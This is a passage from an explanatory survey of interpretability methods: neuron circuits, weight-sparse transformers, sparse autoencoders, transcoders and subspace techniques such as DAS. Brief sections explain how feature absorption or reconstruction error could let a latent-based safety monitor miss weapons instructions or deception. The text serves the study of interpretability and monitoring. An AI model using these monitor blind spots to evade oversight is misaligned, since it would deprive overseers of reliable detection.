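RelP halves the gradient at Llama's neurons so that the scores in each layer add up to the same total. Each neuron's activation is $a = s\,g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are readings of the residual stream and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $g$. RelP holds $s$ fixed, so doubling the input doubles both $g$ and $u$ and quadruples $a$. Multiplying the input by the gradient therefore gives $2a$, and without the halving, importance would double each time it passed back through an MLP. The simplifications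 affect only the ranking, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching similarly sized circuits of SAE latents. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million units to choose from. The SAE circuits had some advantage because they could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. The 100-fold gap between neurons and MLP outputs also appeared in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, where neurons came close to SAEs. Using larger SAEs in those models barely changed the size of the SAE circuits.

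Starting from the thousand highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues still needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read by eye.

### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers next asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Anthropic researchers had earlier used a kind of sparse dictionary to find this intermediate step in one of their Claude models.

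RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues used automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron to choose 23 by hand and sort them into six groups: the word "capital", the word "state", Texas, Dallas, saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin". These groups matched those in the Anthropic study, which used a different model and kind of unit.

To test the labels, the researchers multiplied the values in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Rescaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 questions of this kind, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

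The interventions are good evidence that these neurons take part in the reasoning, but weaker evidence that the circuit as a whole is readable. The researchers selected the 23 neurons for having meaningful descriptions and did not explain the other 234. They had also removed 12 neurons that were active on every task. Some of the chosen neurons fit their groups only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un".

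A neuron's description can also miss its role in a circuit. On addition problems with numbers up to 99, the researchers found neurons whose importance depended on the last digit of the sum, with at least one for each digit from 0 to 9. The automatic description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 concerned years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents, and did not mention arithmetic.

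### What templates leave out

The agreement tasks are the biggest limit on these results. Sentences from one template differ almost only in the words that fill the slots. Ablation sets neurons to their average value over those sentences, so it preserves whatever the sentences share, such as being in English or being about to reach a verb, without adding to the neuron count. The 200 neurons therefore account for the difference between singular and plural in one sentence pattern. They do not explain how Llama handles agreement in ordinary prose, and still less how it does something open-ended like writing an argument. Neurons still did well when Arora and colleagues ranked them without using the paired sentences, but the sentences they used came from the same templates.

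Templates also hide polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to plural subjects and to some unrelated topic will look clean on sentences that never mention the topic. Even the agreement circuits contained mixed cases, such as a neuron in layer 30 that is positive at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. Treating positive and negative values as two units helps with such neurons, but may not be enough. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons split this way were about as clean as dictionary latents at their highest values but clearly polysemantic over their full range, though many of the latents were near-copies of neurons.

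A circuit can thus be small even if its neurons each have several meanings. Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them.

### Training networks with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) returned to the other hope from 2020, to train networks without polysemantic neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, gradually keeping fewer until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

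In a network with sparse weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many coordinates. Sparse weights also prevent the stream from being rotated freely, because a rotation generally turns the zeros in the weight matrices into nonzero values. The coordinates of the stream therefore become plausible units of analysis, along with the neurons.

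Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average. They took the average over the general training data rather than just the task, which makes the test harder than the one for Llama. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

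One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, counting neurons and individual coordinates. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might have been able to find the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

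A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, two brackets where one was needed. Predicting new errors is stronger evidence of understanding than reproducing behaviour the researchers had already seen. But they had chosen these circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. On harder tasks, some nodes were still polysemantic.

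In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speech". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model had rules that passed reliably, against 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. These two models differ in more than sparsity. In a better-matched pair with the same architecture, trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. The rules describe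 when a weight matters without fully explaining what it does, and most of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train leading models this way. A LessWrong post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, gives their main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

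To study models already in use, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same approach had a weaker effect on a second task. The researchers note that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The method therefore again depends on an approximate learned translation when it is applied to an existing model.

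## The case for features learned by sparse dictionaries

Researchers at Anthropic turned to sparse dictionaries after failing to train language models whose neurons each had a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to have few neurons active at once, and in the extreme case only one. Superposition is impossible when only one neuron is active, yet individual neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

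Bricken and colleagues use a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, to explain why a neuron can have more than one meaning even when activations are sparse. The text contains four equally common features, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for only the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation sparsity alone would not give each neuron a single meaning, and they decomposed the activations of ordinary models instead.

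### Recovering more features than dimensions

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues for dictionaries on the grounds that the sparsity which makes superposition worthwhile may also let researchers recover the features.

Two dimensions are enough to show why this could work. Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers, along the directions

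$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

and a researcher observes the activation (2, 0). There are three unknown strengths and only two equations. Strengths of 2, 0 and 0 fit the activation, but so do 3, 1 and 1, or 4, 2 and 2, because the three directions add up to zero. Only one of the solutions has a single active feature. If the researcher knows that features are rarely active together, that is the one to choose.

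The researcher also has to find the directions. If the three features are seldom active together, a plot of many activations shows three rays from the origin, one along each feature's direction, but if all three are always active, it shows a cloud. Nobody can visually inspect such a plot in thousands of dimensions, so an algorithm has to fit the directions.

Finding the sparsest solution exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several established approximation methods but settled on the sparse autoencoder, a weaker method, because it can learn from billions of activations. They also thought its weakness might help, since a very powerful method could recover features that the network itself cannot read. The first half of an autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as powerful as one.

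### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an *encoder*, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list of latent values, and a *decoder*, which turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder measures $x$ along $w_i$, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction $d_i$ and adds everything up. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average over many activations of

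$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the latent values and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The sparsity setting $\lambda$ controls the weight of the penalty relative to the error. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by making the values tiny and the directions very long.

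Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above and uses them for both encoder and decoder, with $b_i = -0.05$, $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. It receives the activation (1.9, 0.2). The encoder computes 1.85, −0.83 and −1.17, and ReLU leaves 1.85, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is therefore (1.85, 0). Its squared error is $0.05^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.0425$ and the penalty is 0.185, for a total of 0.2275. A latent value of 1.9 would make the reconstruction more accurate but raise the total to 0.23. The penalty thus makes active latents slightly too weak, an effect called *shrinkage*.

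The same SAE fails when the first two features are both active with strength 2, because two active features out of three in two dimensions is too dense for this encoder. The activation is then (1, 1.73), the encoder outputs 0.95 for each feature, and the reconstruction is about half as long as it should be.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its "TopK" encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. Another version, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU gives the best reconstructions at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning. They also say that a dictionary with better reconstruction and sparsity scores is not reliably more useful.

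### Labelling a latent and testing the label

Training produces numbered directions without names. To label a direction, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. This description is a tentative label that still needs to be tested.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the labels of several latents fitted the passages that activated them, using about a thousand passages per latent and a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean fit to the marked text). For the latent labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The latent was also active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on pictures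 of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

The researchers interpreted another latent by ruling out alternatives. It was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code, and on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it did not detect typing errors in general. It was also active on division by zero and other invalid operations, and the researchers settled on the label "errors in code".

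They then held the latent at three times its normal maximum while the model read a correct program, and the model produced an error message. When they held it at a large negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. When they held a latent for addition at a high value, the model answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2. These results are independent evidence for the labels, because SAE training doesn't use a latent's effect on the output.

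Setting a latent to several times its normal maximum may, however, have effects that the latent never has in ordinary use. Ablation, which sets a latent to zero from its natural value, is a fairer test of its usual role. Templeton and colleagues ablated each active latent in turn on the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and measured how the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" as the next word changed. The two latents whose removal most reduced the preference for "sad" had been labelled as a wish to be alone and as sadness.

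These tests provide little information about the cases a latent misses. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably a latent is active when its concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" still gets a high score on a common automatic test.

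In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded text without changing its meaning and measured how often latents stayed active. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, common latents nearly always did. Rare ones stayed active about 65% of the time when $k$ was 32 but only 50% when $k$ was 128, even though the larger $k$ gave more accurate reconstructions. A latent is active only if it ranks among the top $k$, and many rare latents were so close to the cutoff that a small change in wording pushed them below it. Some of them may track the wording itself, in which case they should turn off. But an extra training objective that kept latents above their close competitors raised the rate by about nine percentage points with little loss of accuracy, so at least part of the instability came from the training method.

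### Transcoders and dictionaries across layers

An SAE describes a vector at one place in the network. It does not describe how an MLP turns one vector into another. A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict its output:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h' + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Replacing an MLP with a transcoder makes connections between latents easier to read. An active transcoder latent $i$, with activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. If latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $w_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $z_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$. Apart from the rescaling step, $w_j \cdot d_i$ is the same for every prompt. With ordinary SAEs, the original MLP still lies between the two latents, so the effect of one on the other changes with whatever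 else is active. However, a transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, and it could do so through a different computation from the one the neurons perform.

Some features persist through many layers, and if each layer has its own transcoder, such a feature may need a separate latent in each of those layers. A *cross-layer transcoder* lets a latent read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a different output direction for each. All the layers are trained together so that the summed contributions from latents at each layer and earlier ones approximate that layer's MLP output.

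Researchers can then replace every MLP with the cross-layer transcoder. For a given prompt, they fix the attention patterns at their original values and add corrections for the remaining errors, so that the substitute model reproduces the original activations exactly. Attribution graphs, which are used to study circuits, are built from this substitute model. Because the attention heads are not replaced, the latents do not explain why a head attends where it does.

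### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they called the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of various sizes on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Anthropic's public summary lists latents for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew and nutrition statements. A rater who did not know whether each unit was a latent or a neuron scored the latents as much more interpretable. Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science.

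Two laboratories took on the engineering in 2024.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| What the SAE reads | MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Number of latents | 512 to 131,072 | 1, 4 and 34 million | Up to 16 million |
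| Dead latents in the largest dictionary | Not compared | 65% | 7% |

A *dead* latent stays at zero over a long sample of text, here 10 million tokens. By this measure, Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents. The OpenAI team kept more of its latents alive by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to predict what the live ones missed.

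In Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE had found more than copies of neurons. Random latents also scored higher for interpretability than random neurons. Gao and colleagues were more cautious about GPT-4. They wrote that many of the activations they sampled at random did not yet have a single clear meaning, and that their 64-token passages might be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour.

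These scores measure how well one can describe a unit on its own, so they do not conflict with Arora and colleagues' later finding that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of latents.

In 2025, researchers shifted from listing latents to tracing computation through them. Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude models and used them to find the intermediate step "Texas" between Dallas and Austin. Google released Gemma Scope 2, its second collection of open dictionaries, for its Gemma 3 models. Outside researchers depend on such releases because few of them could train dictionaries this large and the largest commercial models are closed to them. Most evidence on how SAEs behave therefore comes from the Llama and Gemma families, as Barez and colleagues point out, and it may not apply to other families.

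### Why rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them in the dictionary of 34 million. They also tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often its name occurred in text.

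As a rule of thumb, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, a concept mentioned about once in 12 million tokens had an even chance. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for the same chance.

This may be because an SAE has a limited number of latents and is trained to minimise its average error, so a latent for a common concept lowers the loss on many more tokens than one for a rare concept. As the dictionary grows, latents become available for rarer concepts. If each concept has to appear some fixed number of times before the SAE can learn it, the training text must grow in proportion too.

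Large SAEs need many weights because they store an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every latent. For a single layer of a model as wide as GPT-3, with 12,288 numbers in its residual stream, 34 million latents would take about 825 billion weights, nearly five times as many as GPT-3 has. A billion latents would take about 25 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same accuracy.

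Adding latents to an SAE does not help if it is trained on the wrong text. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. A dictionary can therefore lack a concept that the model uses often in deployment.

A dictionary can represent a concept without having a separate latent for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Together they identify New York City, so the dictionary needs no third latent for it.

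### The unexplained remainder

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A small error in the activations can still change the model's behaviour a lot, so researchers also measure how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

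An older measure gives the same dictionary a nearly perfect score of 98.2%. On this scale, the intact model scores 100% and a model whose residual vector has been replaced by zeros scores 0%. Replacing the vector with zeros damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

Larger dictionaries reduce the gap, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 30% for a dictionary of 16 million latents and about 20% for an infinitely large one. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but a formula with a nonzero floor on the error fitted the measurements substantially better than one without.

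Gao and colleagues suggest that SAE reconstruction error may be noise that doesn't need explaining. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that it isn't only noise, since a linear function of the original activation predicts much of the error's size and direction. This regularity suggests that SAEs consistently miss some kind of structure.

Some researchers include the dictionary's error in a circuit as an extra unit, which they call an *error node*. Sharkey and colleagues object that this node contains everything the dictionary failed to explain. But researchers can ablate the node to see how much of an answer depends on it.

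The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct matters more for some claims than for others. If setting a latent to zero removes the answer "sad", the latent contributed to that answer, whatever else the SAE missed. But if no latent for deception is active, the model may still represent deception in the part the SAE missed.

### Absorption

A latent can also be inactive when its concept is present and the reconstruction is accurate. In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the concept instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which is inactive on "short" while a latent for "short" is active.

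The sparsity penalty can cause a latent for a general feature to be zero on some inputs that have the feature. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along a unit vector $a$ and "short" along a perpendicular unit vector $b$, so that the activation on "short" is $a + b$. A dictionary with latents for $a$ and $b$ reconstructs it with two active latents of value 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second latent's direction tilts to $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone, with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" latent remains useful for "snake" and "seven" but is now zero on "short". Training a TopK dictionary favors the tilted direction for a similar reason, since it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

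The general latent's strongest examples all start with S, so they don't reveal this exception. Such exceptions are most dangerous when latents are used for monitoring, because a latent labelled "instructions for making weapons" could fail to activate on a weapon that has its own latent.

The information is still present in the dictionary as a whole. In the example, the reconstruction is still $a + b$, and measuring it along $a$ gives the full value of 1. Researchers can therefore look for absorption by training a linear probe for the general concept and finding inputs where the probe's output is high, the latent is zero, and another active latent points partly in the probe's direction. This works only for concepts that someone has thought to check, and a researcher who already has a good probe for a concept may have little need for the latent.

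### The strong feature hypothesis

SAEs rely on the *linear representation hypothesis* that networks represent concepts as directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are represented this way, from a strong version, that all are. Successful probes, interventions and SAE latents support the weak version. Sharkey and colleagues cite small models for which the strong version is false.

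Critics charge that much work on dictionaries assumes that a model consists of directions that each have a simple meaning, and that a long enough list of them would explain the model. A sparse autoencoder cannot test this assumption, because it returns a list of directions whatever it is trained on. Ranking latents by how easily people can label them from example texts does not test it either. A program's loop counter has a precise role that no passage of text would reveal, and a network may contain similar variables.

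Some knowledge may not correspond to any variable. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of a score it computed by searching millions of continuations. It stores the score, but it need not store a reason for the preference. If some of a language model's knowledge is of this kind, no dictionary of any size will contain it.

Templeton and colleagues found no feature for 40% of the London boroughs, and inferred that Sonnet probably contains many more features than they had found. The disagreement is over whether the model must have a direction for every borough it can name, as this inference requires. It might also be able to produce a name from a combination of other latents, or by a process that never represents the borough separately.

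A larger dictionary might even hide such combinations. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary of six latents describes it well, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, by the same arithmetic as in absorption, but it hides the fact that colour and shape vary independently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary has a latent for every activation and reconstructs everything perfectly without revealing any structure.

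Defenders do not need the strong hypothesis for most of what they have shown. Bricken and colleagues explicitly left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. The latent for errors in code changed the model's output in the predicted way, and it would have done so even if half of what the model had learned took some other form. Defenders need the strong hypothesis only if they plan to list every feature in a model, check each one for danger and declare the model safe. Templeton and colleagues did find latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Sonnet, but they warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

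## The case for directions and subspaces tied to a concept

A researcher can test whether a model represents deception without listing everything else it represents. They can collect inputs with and without the concept and look for the part of activation space that distinguishes them. The unit of analysis is then a direction, or a subspace of several directions, and the rest of the activation can stay unexplained. This method requires no dictionary, and it leaves no reconstruction error because it does not replace the original activation with an approximation. However, it finds only concepts that someone has thought to name.

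### Means, probes and swaps

The simplest procedure is the *difference of means*. The researcher averages the activations over the examples with the concept, does the same for the examples without it, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Properties that are equally common in both sets cancel out. If the dishonest examples are also longer, $v$ will reflect example length as well as dishonesty.

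A linear probe trained on the same data often gives a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to an activation of two numbers, and unrelated properties add normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 to the first number and 9 to the second. The difference of means is (1, 1). The best linear probe has direction (1, 0.11), giving the second number little weight because it is so noisy. The probe detects the concept better, but the difference of means is closer to what the network adds when the concept is present. Steering the model by adding the probe's direction therefore changes the activation in a different way than the concept does.

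Neither procedure looks at what later layers do, so either can return a direction that nothing in the network reads. A probe can also fit meaningless labels when the dimension is high, as Cover's theorem shows. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead chooses a subspace by its effect on the output. It starts with a hypothesis that the network computes some variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. The researcher runs the network on a base input $B$ and a source input $A$, and replaces only the part of $B$'s activation that lies in the subspace with the same part of $A$'s:

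$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + VV^\top (h_A - h_B)$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and $VV^\top$ projects onto it. With a single column $v$, the formula becomes $h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$.

Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations stores number along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, with a reading of 5 for singular and −5 for plural. Along the perpendicular direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$ it stores tense, with 0 for present and 5 for past. The base sentence is singular and present, so its activation is (3, 4). The source is plural and past, so its activation is (−7, −1). Swapping along $v$ gives

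$$(3,4) + (-5-5)\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (-3,-4)$$

which reads −5 for number and 0 for tense. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now produce "are" instead of "is", and not "were". Swapping the first neuron instead gives (−7, 4), which reads −1 for number and 8 for tense. Neither value occurs in normal use, so an experiment on single neurons would miss a variable that the network stores perfectly cleanly.

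Nobody knows $v$ in advance, so DAS starts with a random $V$, makes many swaps, compares each output with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjusts $V$ by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then makes swaps with new pairs of inputs. The share of these swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives two results in favour of DAS. The first concerns a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both unmatched. DAS showed that the network carried out the obvious two-step computation exactly, but only in directions that combined many neurons. The second concerns Alpaca, a language model that solved a simple reasoning problem. There, DAS had an accuracy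 of about 85% even on kinds of input that it had not used in its search.

### Finding which name came first

If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in the eighth and ninth of the model's twelve layers signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in the last three layers use this signal to attend to the other name. Because the signal has only two values, a single direction should be enough to represent it.

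Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to search for that direction in the residual stream after the ninth layer. They swapped the component along it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The model then chose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% when they swapped the whole residual vector. The test sentences had different names, objects and wording from the training sentences. They also calculated, from the later heads alone, which direction would most shift attention from one name to the other. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, whereas two random directions in a space of this dimension typically have a cosine of 0.036.

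Wu and colleagues repeated the search and then tried to narrow the location to single heads. In the ninth layer, no single head gave an accuracy above zero, and the two most important together gave less than 20%. This result favours the direction over the head as the unit for this variable. It is weaker evidence that every head matters, because the measure counts only swaps that change the model's answer, so a head that supplies a third of the signal can score zero.

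### Weekdays on a circle

One direction is too small a unit for some concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, define when a feature needs several dimensions. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in $d_f$ dimensions to each input where the feature is active. The feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift the resulting cloud of points so that its coordinates split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

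- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The cloud consists of two parts that do not overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero.

Latitude and longitude could meet the independence condition, in which case a place's location would be two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds could meet the other condition if each had its own direction, because a word names only one breed. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can make it meet either condition.

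If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate is the same for both. The coordinates also depend on each other, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1. Swapping values along one direction doesn't turn Monday into Thursday either. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and replacing Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's gives (−0.90, 0), halfway between Thursday and Friday.

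Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such circles. They grouped latents that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting clouds of points. In GPT-2 small, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. Real clouds never meet the definition exactly, so the researchers scored each one by how much information $a$ still gives about $b$ when the two are separated as well as possible, and by how many points lie near zero along some direction. The circles were among the highest-scoring candidates on both measures.

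A circle could be a harmless pattern that the model ignores. To check, Engels and colleagues asked questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of the 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B scored 29 and 143. They trained a probe to map activations to points on the circle:

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

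where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. To limit overfitting, the probe could use only the five directions along which the activations varied most. The researchers then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They needed the averaging because other parts of the activation also carried the day, and changing the circle alone had a weaker effect. The experiment therefore shows that the circle is enough to determine the day, but not that the day is stored nowhere else.

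Engels and colleagues also tried a grid of positions in the plane, and Mistral's answers indicated that it uses the angle to determine the day. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" landed slightly towards Sunday. The representations of the answer formed a circle in a late layer, once the researchers had subtracted what the starting day and the number of days each explained separately.

Engels and colleagues did not find a small set of neurons that performs a rotation, which would be a natural way to add days because it wraps round from Sunday to Monday. GPT-2 has the circles but answers only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The researchers also found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. The results rule out the claim that every feature is a single direction, but the subspace remains a possible unit because each circle lies in a plane.

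### Curves spread over many latents

A quantity that does not repeat forms an open curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has to track how many characters are already on a line of text to start a new one at the right point, and its counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Because the curve bends, a flat cut can slice off a section in the middle, so a neuron that measures one direction and applies a threshold can respond to 40 alone. If the counts lay on a straight line, the neuron could only separate high counts from low ones.

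In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes for colours, temperatures, ages and dates in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes *manifolds*, though they admit the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". When they gradually moved an activation from one value to another, such as Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

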